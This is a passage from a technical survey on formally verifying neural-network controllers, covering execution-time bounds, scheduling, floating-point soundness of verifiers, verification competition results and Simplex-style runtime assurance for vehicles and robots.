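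Allowing for every legal behaviour makes it harder to prove that the car gets anywhere. "The car reaches its destination" is easy to write as F(at_goal), but if other drivers may block the road for ever, the property is false. Engineers can add an assumption:

G(F(road_clear)) → F(at_goal)

One property to prove is that the car eventually arrives if the road keeps becoming clear. This can still be false if the gaps in traffic are too short to use. A stronger assumption about the gaps may make the property provable, but the proof then depends on how people drive. Safety alone is much easier to prove, because a car can avoid running into anything by never moving.

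Goals stated in ordinary language are even harder to verify. Lin and colleagues gave their language model the command "do not change lanes too often". An engineer could verify a limit of one lane change per minute instead, but that limit would be the engineer's choice. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Their method uses laser distances, which don't show what a glass is, so it can't express the rule.

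The table grades planning properties by what tools could do with them in 2026.

| Grade | Property | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provable for the planner | A policy never chooses a given action in a stated set of states | Small networks with few inputs |
| Provable for the planner | A policy never brings the system into an unsafe state | Known equations of motion, about 12 state variables at most |
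| Checkable per plan | The trajectory avoids every place others could legally be, and a safe fallback exists | Correct detection of obstacles; about 36 ms per check |
| Checkable per plan | The trajectory keeps a safe distance and obeys the speed limit | Agreed numbers for reaction times and braking |
| Checkable per plan | A language model's plan satisfies a temporal-logic formula | Correct translation of the plan and the rule |
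| Measurable only by statistics | How often the car reaches its destination in ordinary traffic | Other people may block the road |
| Measurable only by statistics | How often a prediction of human movement is right | No equations describe what people will choose to do |
| Measurable only by statistics | How often a robot controlled entirely by a VLA has a collision | The model is too large for current verifiers |
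| Not formally statable today | The robot puts fragile things somewhere safe | No definition of "fragile" or "safe" in terms of sensor readings |
| Not formally statable today | The plan does what the user meant | The instruction doesn't fully determine the meaning |

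## Can the deadline be guaranteed when a neural network is in the loop?

The times that Pek and Althoff measured for their plan checker don't show how long the next check will take, and the same is true of measured times for the vision and braking networks. Guaranteeing the deadline requires an upper bound on the time each program takes by itself, and another on the time it spends waiting for other programs that use the same hardware. The proof about the control loop must then hold with the total delay included.

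### How long one run can take

Static analysis bounds the worst-case execution time without running the program. It has four steps:

1. List the paths that the compiled program can take.
2. Find the largest number of times each loop can repeat.
3. Bound the time of each short block of instructions, using a model of the processor.
4. Find the path with the largest total time.

Most of the timing analysis is easy for a plain feedforward network, in which data passes through each layer once. The braking network, with its hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, performs 2 · 400 + 400 · 300 + 300 · 1 = 121,100 multiplications whatever the distance and speed. The amount of work in a decision tree varies more, because some inputs require many more tests than others. *WCDT* (2025) describes a way to arrange a tree's code so that its slowest path takes less time, whereas earlier methods reduced only the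 average time.

Bounding the time each instruction takes is harder because that time depends on the hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose reading a number takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 100 from main memory. Reading the braking network's 122,000 weights and biases then takes 0.12 ms if they are all in the cache and 12 ms if none are. Without proof that any of them are in the cache, the bound must allow for 12 ms. Other processor cores that use the same main memory can add further delays.

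ACETONE, a code generator for aircraft software, turns a trained network into simple C code, and the analysis tool OTAWA can bound that code's execution time on one core. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) spread the work over several cores. They treat each layer as a task with a worst-case time and compute a fixed schedule in advance that accounts for the time to pass data between cores. The schedule may run the same layer on two cores if that takes less time than copying the result.

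Extra cores help only if some layers can run in parallel. LeNet-5, a small image classifier, is a single chain of layers, so engineers first have to split some of them into parallel branches. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin to every bound to allow for cores slowing one another when they use memory at the same time. They don't analyse how large that slowdown is, so the result is a guarantee only if the margin is large enough.

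The alternative is to time many runs and take the longest. This gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a later run could take longer. As with perception errors, if 299 independent runs all meet the deadline, we can be 95% confident only that at least 99% of runs will meet it. In a 20 Hz loop, the remaining 1% could mean a late result every five seconds on average. Statistical methods can extrapolate from measured times to rarer delays, but they become unreliable if delays in successive runs are related.

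### When the running time depends on the input

An early-exit network stops partway if its confidence score is already high enough. Suppose a full run takes 25 ms, and adding an early exit means pausing after 10 ms for a 1 ms check of the score. An easy image then takes 11 ms and a hard one 26 ms. If 80% of images are easy, the average falls from 25 to 14 ms, but the worst case, which a static analysis has to use, rises from 25 to 26 ms.

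Object detectors usually run a second program that removes duplicate boxes by comparing them in pairs. With 20 boxes, it makes at most 190 comparisons. With all 845 boxes from the reduced YOLOv2 detector, it could make 356,590. Engineers can limit the time by keeping only the 100 boxes with the highest scores, which need at most 4,950 comparisons. But in a crowded scene, this could discard the box around the obstacle, so a proof about detection has to include the 100-box limit.

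Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the number of tokens varies. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, measured a median of 24.26 ms per token for a small language model on a Jetson Orin, a family of computers for robots and vehicles. At that speed, the model produces two tokens in a 50 ms control period, and an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 49 seconds. Limiting the number of tokens bounds the total time only if the time per token is also bounded.

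The time per token isn't constant either, because the model must read more stored data as the text grows. Kang found that the time rose by about 2.6% over 2,000 tokens. With a tight deadline for each token, this rise increased the share of late tokens from 0.83% to 9.9%.

### Several tasks on one processor

The perception program usually shares its processor with other tasks. Response-time analysis bounds the time from the moment a task is ready to run until it finishes, including interruptions by more urgent tasks. For a task with worst-case execution time C, the response time R satisfies

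R = C + sum over higher-priority tasks j of ceil(R / Tj) · Cj

where Tj is the period of task j, Cj is its worst-case execution time, and ceil rounds up to a whole number. The expression ceil(R / Tj) counts how often task j can start before the first task finishes. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until R stops changing.

Suppose a car runs three tasks on one processor. Control has the highest priority and takes 2 ms every 10 ms. Sensor fusion, which combines the distance estimate with other readings, takes 5 ms every 20 ms. Perception has the lowest priority and must finish within its period of 50 ms. The table gives the calculation for two perception execution times.

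| Calculation | Perception takes 25 ms | Perception takes 26 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 26 |
| First repetition | 25 + 3 · 2 + 2 · 5 = 41 | 26 + 3 · 2 + 2 · 5 = 42 |
| Second repetition | 25 + 5 · 2 + 3 · 5 = 50 | 26 + 5 · 2 + 3 · 5 = 51 |
| Third repetition | 25 + 5 · 2 + 3 · 5 = 50 | 26 + 6 · 2 + 3 · 5 = 53 |
| Fourth repetition | – | 26 + 6 · 2 + 3 · 5 = 53 |

If perception needs 25 ms of processor time, it finishes exactly on its deadline. If it needs 26 ms, it finishes 3 ms late, because the extra millisecond of work has to wait for another 2 ms run of the control task. The three tasks then use 2/10 + 5/20 + 26/50 = 97% of the processor's time, so a task can miss its deadline even when the processor is not fully loaded. The early exit described above would cause this miss, even though it reduces the average load.

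With several processors, the total load is even less useful for predicting whether jobs will meet their deadlines. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three 6 ms jobs on two processors with a deadline of 10 ms. The jobs need 18 of the 20 ms available, but two of them have to run one after the other on the same processor, which takes 12 ms.

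The formula also assumes that an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one immediately. Many accelerators can't pause a computation and resume it later. If perception ran as one uninterruptible block of 25 ms, control could wait almost 25 ms to start and miss its 10 ms deadline. Engineers can divide the network into stages and let urgent tasks run between them. If no stage takes longer than 3 ms, control finishes within 3 + 2 = 5 ms.

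### Graphics processors and other accelerators

Large vision networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), where timing is much harder to bound. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested whether dividing an NVIDIA GPU between two programs keeps one from delaying the other. They first measured the highest rate at which each of six networks could process thousands of images without a late result. Then they ran two copies of the same network at once, one at its highest rate and the other at increasing rates.

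The tests on the A100, a data-centre GPU, used MIG, which gives each program its own processing units and memory. Almost no results were late for a medium-sized network, but some were for the largest networks. The Jetson Orin Nano doesn't support MIG, so the tests on it used Green Contexts, which reserve processing units but not memory. Running two networks brought the computer close to its power limit of about 20 W, and the GPU's clock dropped to about half its maximum speed. Late results became common, although they almost disappeared on a larger Jetson with a higher power limit.

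These tests measure delays but do not prove a bound on them. They are also strict, because each deadline was the shortest the network had met when running alone. A real system could allow longer deadlines, but dividing the GPU also slows the network. On the Orin Nano, the largest network processed 33 images per second with the whole GPU and 18 with half of it, which is too slow for a 20 Hz loop.

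Even a network with the GPU to itself can miss its deadline if the hardware settings change. In eight of Kang's tests, each with 100,000 runs at fixed clock speeds, 99.99% of runs took at most 10% longer than the median. But the Jetson's 15 W and 25 W power modes use different memory speeds. Kang timed a network in the 25 W mode, used those times to choose the slowest GPU clock speed that should meet a deadline of about 5 ms, and then switched to the 15 W mode. Between 25% and 28% of results were late. Choosing a new clock speed took only two more measurements at the lower memory speed, and it reduced the share of late results to 0.9% or less.

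*DARIS* (Babaei, 2025), a GPU scheduler for soft deadlines, also relies on measurements. It replaces the worst-case execution time with the longest time in a recent window of runs. It divides each network into stages and gives each stage a share of the deadline proportional to its longest recent time. If three stages recently took up to 5, 10 and 10 ms, and the network's deadline is 50 ms, the stages get 10, 20 and 20 ms.

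Babaei tested the DARIS scheduler with 50% more work than the GPU could handle, and no high-priority results were late in the main experiments. In the configurations with the highest throughput, at most about 2% of accepted low-priority jobs finished late. This rate excludes the low-priority jobs that DARIS rejects when the GPU is too busy. Babaei says DARIS can't guarantee high-priority deadlines, because a future run may take longer than any in the window of past runs.

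Another approach is to build hardware that is easier to analyse. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor in which each computing core works only from its own small memory. A separate management core copies data in and out on a schedule computed in advance. Only the main memory has variable access times, so the schedule must allow for the slowest access. Kirschner and colleagues argue that engineers can therefore bound each core's time separately and combine the results. The method needs extra assumptions if the data transfers depend on the input, as they do when a program saves time by skipping multiplications by zero.

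Kirschner and colleagues timed matrix multiplication rather than computing such a bound or running a whole network. They multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times on each version of a prototype, and the time varied very little. The best version, with eight cores, would take a median of 4.33 seconds per run at its maximum clock speed, which is about 250 million individual multiplications per second. At that rate, a vision network that needs a billion multiplications per image would take about four seconds per image. The prototype uses a reprogrammable chip, and a dedicated chip would probably be much faster.

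Blanco and colleagues, whose paper was accepted at the real-time systems conference RTNS 2026, do prove that hard deadlines hold, provided that the execution times they start from are true upper bounds. Their system runs hard and soft tasks on several accelerators. Before operation, they compute a reference schedule in which every hard task meets its deadline. During operation, a learned scheduler proposes a different schedule every 5 ms, to fit in more soft tasks. A simple program accepts the proposal only if it meets four conditions:

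- The proposed schedule is possible, so no accelerator runs two jobs at once and no layer starts before its inputs are ready.
- Every hard job that finishes in the proposed schedule meets its deadline.
- The proposed schedule completes all the hard work that the reference schedule would have completed by the same point.
- Every result is ready by the time the reference schedule needs it for a later layer.

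If a proposal fails, the system follows the reference schedule and drops the soft work in the proposal. The proof resembles the one for fail-safe trajectories. It holds whatever the learned scheduler proposes, because the system always has a verified schedule to return to.

In simulations with six accelerators and frequent soft requests, the system met every hard deadline and 81.4% of the soft ones, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. Without the check, the learned scheduler missed 0.2% of the hard deadlines, which in a 20 Hz loop would mean a late result about every 25 seconds.

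The simulations used measured execution times, which don't establish the bounds the proof needs. A processor such as MultiVic could in principle provide those bounds. None of these five projects proves a bound on the running time of a complete vision network on a GPU or other accelerator.

### From task deadlines to the delay in the loop

Even if every task meets its deadline, the delay from image to brake command can be longer than one control period. In the three-task example, perception finishes within 50 ms. Its result may wait up to 20 ms for the next run of fusion, which finishes within 7 ms of becoming ready. The fused estimate may wait up to another 10 ms for control, which takes 2 ms. The total delay is at most 50 + 20 + 7 + 10 + 2 = 89 ms. A car at 20 m/s travels about 1.8 m in 89 ms.

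This bound allows for any offset between the tasks' timers. If all three tasks start from the same clock, a result ready at 50 ms waits until fusion runs at 60 ms, and fusion finishes by 67 ms. Control then runs at 70 ms and finishes by 72 ms, so the longest delay is 72 ms, which saves about 0.3 m.

Timed automata make it possible to automate this reasoning for larger systems. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with one or more clocks. For perception, the states might be "waiting", "running" and "late", and an image would start a clock at zero. The automaton can return to "waiting" once the clock reaches the shortest running time, and it enters "late" if the clock passes 50 ms. A model checker such as UPPAAL groups clock values that allow the same behaviour, so it can cover infinitely many timings in a finite search.

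The network appears in the automaton only as a shortest and a longest running time, so a larger network doesn't make the automaton larger. Interruptions are a problem because a clock that measures a task's own running time has to pause while another task runs. Ordinary timed automata can't pause a clock, and an exact search may never finish for stopwatch automata, which can. Engineers can use response times from the formula instead, but the bounds are looser.

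### Late and missing commands

The loop proof can include a fixed delay by treating the previous command as part of the state. If every command in the braking benchmark arrives exactly one period late, the equations become

d(next) = d − 0.05 · v

v(next) = v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · u)

u(next) = N(d, v)

where u is the command now in force and N is the network. The verifier then follows three variables instead of two. A delay of 72 or 89 ms lasts into the second period, so the verifier has to store two earlier commands.

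Jitter is variation in the delay. If a new command arrives τ seconds after the start of a period, the brakes follow the old command until then and the new one for the rest of the period:

v(next) = v − 0.05 · 2.53 − 5.40 · (τ · u_old + (0.05 − τ) · u_new)

Suppose the command changes from 0 to 1, and τ can be from 10 to 30 ms. The car then loses between 0.23 and 0.34 m/s in that period. The verifier has to include this whole range, which makes the reachable set larger.

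A system may also tolerate some missed deadlines. A weakly hard constraint allows at most m misses in any k consecutive periods. Take a system that is unstable without control:

x(next) = 1.2 · x + u, with u = −0.7 · x

In each period, x halves if the command arrives and grows by 20% if the command is lost and u is zero. If at most three commands are lost in any four periods, x shrinks over four periods to at most 1.2³ · 0.5 ≈ 0.86 of its earlier size. If four are lost in every five periods, x grows by about 4% over five periods.

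A low average miss rate doesn't provide this protection. Sixteen losses in 1,000 periods are only 1.6%, but 16 in a row multiply x by 1.2^16, or about 18. Kang observed bursts of up to 16 late results. After one late result, the chance that the next was also late reached 74%, compared with about 0.1% if late results had been independent.

To prove safety under a weakly hard constraint, the verifier keeps a separate reachable set for each pattern of recent deadline misses. If the limit is two misses in any ten consecutive periods, the previous nine periods have 46 possible patterns. A separate analysis of the schedule must prove that the limit holds, because measured miss rates can't.

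In the running example, the car has a margin of 4.8 m. A delay of 89 ms uses 1.8 m of it, which leaves 3 m. If the car should start braking but keeps its old braking command of zero whenever a result is missing, each miss can use up another metre. The car can therefore tolerate at most three misses in a row, and three would leave no margin for errors in the distance estimate or weaker braking.

### The same controller with two timing models

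The single pendulum in the 2026 ARCH-COMP comparison shows how much the timing model can matter. A network controls the torque on an inverted pendulum that starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start.

Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. When the controller updates continuously, as immrax assumes, a simulated run from the largest starting angle and speed was still outside the required range after half a second, so the failure comes from that model's behaviour rather than from loose bounds.

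A proof for one timing model doesn't apply to another, even one with less delay. The pendulum probably behaves differently under continuous updates because the network pushes less as the pendulum approaches upright, and a controller that always acts on the current state weakens its push immediately. Holding the output keeps the earlier, stronger push for up to 0.05 seconds longer.

The same applies to the braking benchmark, whose equations leave out computing time. The three tasks described here would add a delay of up to 72 ms, so the verifier would have to reanalyse the benchmark's 6,536 safe greyscale cells with that delay included.

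## Does the proof still hold for the program that runs?

A timing analysis examines the compiled program, but most proofs about a network's output treat the network as a function on real numbers. A processor rounds the result of nearly every operation. Parallel hardware splits a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order on each run. Engineers also often replace the trained weights with 8-bit integers. The function in the proof and the compiled program can therefore give different outputs for the same input. The verifier is also a program, so it can be wrong about the function.

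### How the order of additions changes a decision

A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, and a 32-bit one about 7. The processor rounds after each addition, so the total depends on the order. Suppose the last step of a network adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the car releases its brake if the total is above 0.6. On real numbers the total is exactly 0.6, and the brake stays on. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is one of these:

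(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A program that adds from left to right releases the brake, even though a correct proof about the real-number network says that it can't.

The difference can be much larger when the terms are large. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 0 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic because 2^53 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. In the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the result is 1. The result also depends on the precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

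In a network with moderate weights, the differences are usually small. A textbook bound for a sum of n products is

error ≤ about n · r · ( |w1 · x1| + … + |wn · xn| )

where r is the largest relative error of one operation, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for every order of the additions, as long as no number is too large or too small for the format. Each unit in the braking network's second hidden layer adds 400 products. If their sizes total 100, the error is at most 0.0024.

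If the error in the final braking command is at most 0.001, engineers can guarantee that the program's command is at least 0.9 by proving that the real-number command is at least 0.901. Even if the program always braked 0.001 too weakly, a car at 20 m/s would need only 2 cm more to stop. A choice between labels or manoeuvres is more fragile, because even a tiny error can reverse it when two scores are nearly equal. For these choices, the proof has to show that the winning score leads by more than the possible error.

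### Networks that mislead a verifier

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit rounding errors to invalidate a verifier's guarantee. The same weakness made CROWN give wrong results when a network's weights or design were changed. A 2021 attack used numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver.

Szász and colleagues attack verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. They build networks that use sums like the ones above to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic. These networks classify images normally in most environments, but when the sums detect the environment the attacker has chosen, they change the network's answers to most images. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of such networks correctly.

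A verifier's bounds can contain the exact result of a sum but not the result the program computes. An interval verifier that computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right gets a range containing only the exact answer, 1. A program that adds 1 to 2^53 first gets 0 because of rounding, which is outside that range. Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound if its bounds also contain the program's results, and they knew of no verifier that achieves this when the order of addition can vary from run to run.

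An attacker must control the weights to add the switch, so it is mainly a danger in networks that a company gets from someone else. A verifier that added the textbook error bound to each sum would return "unknown" instead of a proof, because that bound is about 6 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic. But rounding can change answers even without a switch. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 that produced misclassified inputs only by changing the order of the operations.

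### Wrong answers in the competition

In VNN-COMP, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. On the sentence-classifier benchmark in 2026, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 right answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, and scored zero.

If one tool claims a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one under a strict rule and one that accepted near-violations within a tolerance of one millionth.

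Tolerating near-violations can make a true property appear false. The two-unit network used earlier to compare proof methods satisfies y ≤ 2, but y is exactly 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, so that input would be a "counterexample" if near-violations counted. Under the 2026 rules, therefore, a counterexample whose output misses the violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues use one fixed version of the software to run the network, and acknowledge that rounding in that software can still determine the result in very close cases.

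The table gives the number of wrong results in the main track. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, strict rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
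| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, reports a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other 2026 tools together gave 180 wrong answers out of about 24,300, or 0.7%.

The counts also exclude any false proof that no other tool refutes. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer properties in 2026, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. That is surprising because ACT proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's transformer result may come from a better method or from a bug. Nobody found a counterexample, so the competition results can't show which.

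### Tests with known answers

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using networks with planted counterexamples. The researchers choose an input in advance and train the network to misclassify it but to classify most other inputs correctly and robustly. The usual search for counterexamples then finds nothing, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any success it reports must be wrong because a counterexample exists.

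The benchmark has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A tool that passes could still have bugs that don't affect these networks.

The 2025 competition used 50 instances of this kind. α,β-CROWN received credit for a counterexample to every one, yet NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 of them and CORA 18. Those 30 claims also earned points under the strict rule, but all of them counted as errors with the tolerance of a millionth. Many of the planted counterexamples were evidently so close to the boundary that whether they counted as violations depended on rounding.

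In 2026 the benchmark had 60 instances, some without a planted counterexample. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. That error dropped α,β-CROWN to second place, behind Vibecheck, even though its team had proposed the benchmark, which could have given the tool an advantage.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks. Each network violates its property exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and the benchmark's designer knows the answer to every puzzle. Four tools solved all 100 in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, gave 14 wrong answers, so even simple verifiers need testing.

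### Analysis that allows for rounding

A verifier can remain sound despite its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim this soundness, and in 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors, not graphics processors. The method can handle large networks. In 2025, on a machine without a graphics processor, PyRAT proved 13 of the 18 properties of VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 17 with a graphics processor. PyRAT's two errors under the 2025 tolerance don't refute the soundness claim, because the properties may be true as written.

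Outward rounding gives correct bounds on the real-number network. To cover the deployed program, the verifier must also add the program's rounding errors at every layer, which loosens the bounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs that use a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

### Verifying the quantised network

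Quantisation makes a network faster by replacing each weight with a whole number times a fixed step. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the whole numbers between −127 and 127, the step is 1/127. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of addition no longer affects the result. A sum of 400 products of such numbers is at most 400 · 127 · 127, or about 6.5 million, far below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. Szász and colleagues suggest this kind of arithmetic as a way to make verification practically sound, because its rounding errors have known limits.

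The quantised network is a different function and needs its own proof. Rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. Over 400 inputs between −1 and 1, these changes could total 1.6 in the worst case, although they mostly cancel in practice. A proof for the original network that allowed for that much error would often fail. Verifying the quantised network directly avoids the need for this allowance, but each rounding step turns a straight line into a staircase, which adds many more cases than a ReLU does.

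The competition's traffic-sign networks are an extreme case of quantisation, in which units output only +1 or −1. They have between 905,000 and 1.7 million parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. Because most of the properties are false, these results are weak evidence about how hard proofs would be, but they show that tools can find faults in quantised networks of this size.

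### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, a certificate for y ≤ 2.5 could list the three cases from branch and bound, with the inequalities to add up in each:

- If a ≤ 0, then y ≤ b/2 + 1 = x1/2 − x2/2 + 1. Half of "x1 ≤ 1" plus half of "−x2 ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = 2 · x1. Twice "x1 ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.
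- If a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2. Adding "x1 ≤ 1" and "x2 ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, then does the multiplications and additions with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases or the multipliers, so a bug in the verifier can produce a certificate that fails the check, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof. Only the checker, perhaps a few hundred lines of code, has to be correct.

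The certificate needs an entry for every case, and a hard property can require millions of entries. The verifier must also convert bounds computed in fast, rounded arithmetic into exact ones. Omri Isac, Guy Katz and others demonstrated certificates on the ACAS Xu networks in 2022. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, so its results on large image classifiers still depend on trusting the tools. A certificate for the real-number network also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program.

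### Generating code that engineers can trace

Ordinary machine-learning libraries choose among many routines for the same layer, depending on the hardware, and each routine may add numbers in a different order. ACETONE instead generates C code in which an engineer can match each loop to a layer of the network. When this code runs on one core, the loops fix the order of the additions. A verifier can then use that order in its error bounds if the compiler preserves it. Compilers normally do, unless engineers turn on options that rearrange arithmetic for speed.

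Fixing the order of the additions gives up some of that speed. Spreading a layer over several cores recovers part of it but can change the order, so the error analysis has to cover the parallel version. ACETONE's fixed multi-core schedule at least allows the same order on every run. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues' example, LeNet-5, has only about 60,000 parameters, half as many as the braking network.

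The C code still has to be compiled. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, including its floating-point operations. With such a compiler, an error bound for the C code also applies to the machine code, provided the processor behaves as documented.

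## What can be checked while the system runs?

Most vision networks and planners are too large for anyone to prove that their behaviour is safe, even when they have been compiled correctly. In runtime assurance, engineers leave the network unverified, add a simpler program that can override it, and prove that the machine stays safe whatever the network commands.

F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014, though it monitors a human pilot instead of a neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000. The collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

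### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- An advanced controller, here the neural network, performs well but has no safety proof.
- A backup controller is simple enough to verify.
- A decision module monitors the system and gives control to the backup when necessary.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the design to a driving instructor's car with a second set of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety. It doesn't have to do the network's job, so full braking is enough for the braking car.

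Engineers have to prove that, from every state in which the decision module leaves the network in control, the backup can still keep the system safe after the longest possible delay. The proof must cover anything the network might command during that delay. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. A decision module that always chose the backup would also pass, so the hard part is designing one that leaves the network in control as much as possible.

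The decision module must check that the system can still avoid a failure, not only that none has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time.

### Where the braking car has to switch

The braking car's decision module should switch to full braking when

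d ≤ e + v · Δ + v² / (2a)

Here d is the measured distance, e is the maximum amount by which d can exceed the true distance, and v is the speed. Δ is the longest time before the backup's braking takes effect, and a is the deceleration under full braking.

If d is above this threshold, the true distance is greater than the stopping distance, v · Δ + v²/(2a), so the car stops in time even if the network never brakes. At 20 m/s, with e = 2 m, Δ = 0.15 s and a = 7.93 m/s², the threshold is 2 + 3 + 25.2 = 30.2 m. The car in the running example is 30 m from the obstacle, so the backup should already be in control.

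Each term depends on a result from another part of the verification:

- The error e comes from a perception contract, which engineers can support only with test data.
- The delay Δ comes from the timing analysis. The next image may be 50 ms away, and the three-task example needs up to 89 ms from image to command. That leaves 11 ms for the brakes to respond, so a real car would probably need a larger Δ.
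- The deceleration a comes from the equations of motion. On a wet road with a = 6 m/s², the threshold rises to 38.3 m.

The formula also assumes that the network can't accelerate the car. If the car could accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, the threshold would rise by about 0.8 m. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from that component's assumptions about the others, which avoids analysing the whole system at once.

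These allowances affect normal driving too. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the braking network to stop between 1 and 3 m short of the obstacle, but the threshold never falls below 2 m. If a network braked steadily at 5 m/s² to stop 2 m short, the backup would take over at about 4 m/s, 3.6 m from the obstacle, and stop the car more abruptly than necessary.

For more complicated machines, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) derives the switching rule from a barrier certificate for the backup controller. The decision module uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how far the certificate's value could move before the next decision, and switches to the backup if the value could cross the safety limit. The paper reports that this kept a small power grid safe even when an attacker interfered with its neural controller.

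In traditional Simplex designs, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network and retrains it during operation to correct unsafe behaviour. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a return once the system is safe and stable.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains the switching policy itself, and the learned policy outperformed a hand-designed one in a flight simulator. However, the safety proof depends on the switch, so a learned switch would need its own verification.

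### Recomputing reachable sets while driving

The decision module can compute a reachable set in every control period instead of using a fixed formula. Musau and colleagues did this for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 ms, their program computes boxes that enclose the car's possible positions over the next second if the current command stays in force. If a box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the backup takes over. The network regains control after 30 consecutive safe periods, or 1.5 seconds.

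The program has 25 ms for this calculation. It starts with a coarse enclosure, then halves the time step and recalculates as long as the next pass should finish in time. Enclosures from earlier passes are looser but still sound.

Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation, with two or three cars on the track, at three speeds, and with and without obstacles. They ran each combination five times, for a minute each time. The table shows the totals.

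| Controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Vision network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The paper states that collisions fell for all three controllers, but its figures show an increase for the gap follower, which steers towards the widest opening. All ten of the gap follower's collisions happened at the lowest speed with two cars. The backup was a slower version of the same controller, and nobody had verified it. A longer prediction horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the backup then had control much more often.

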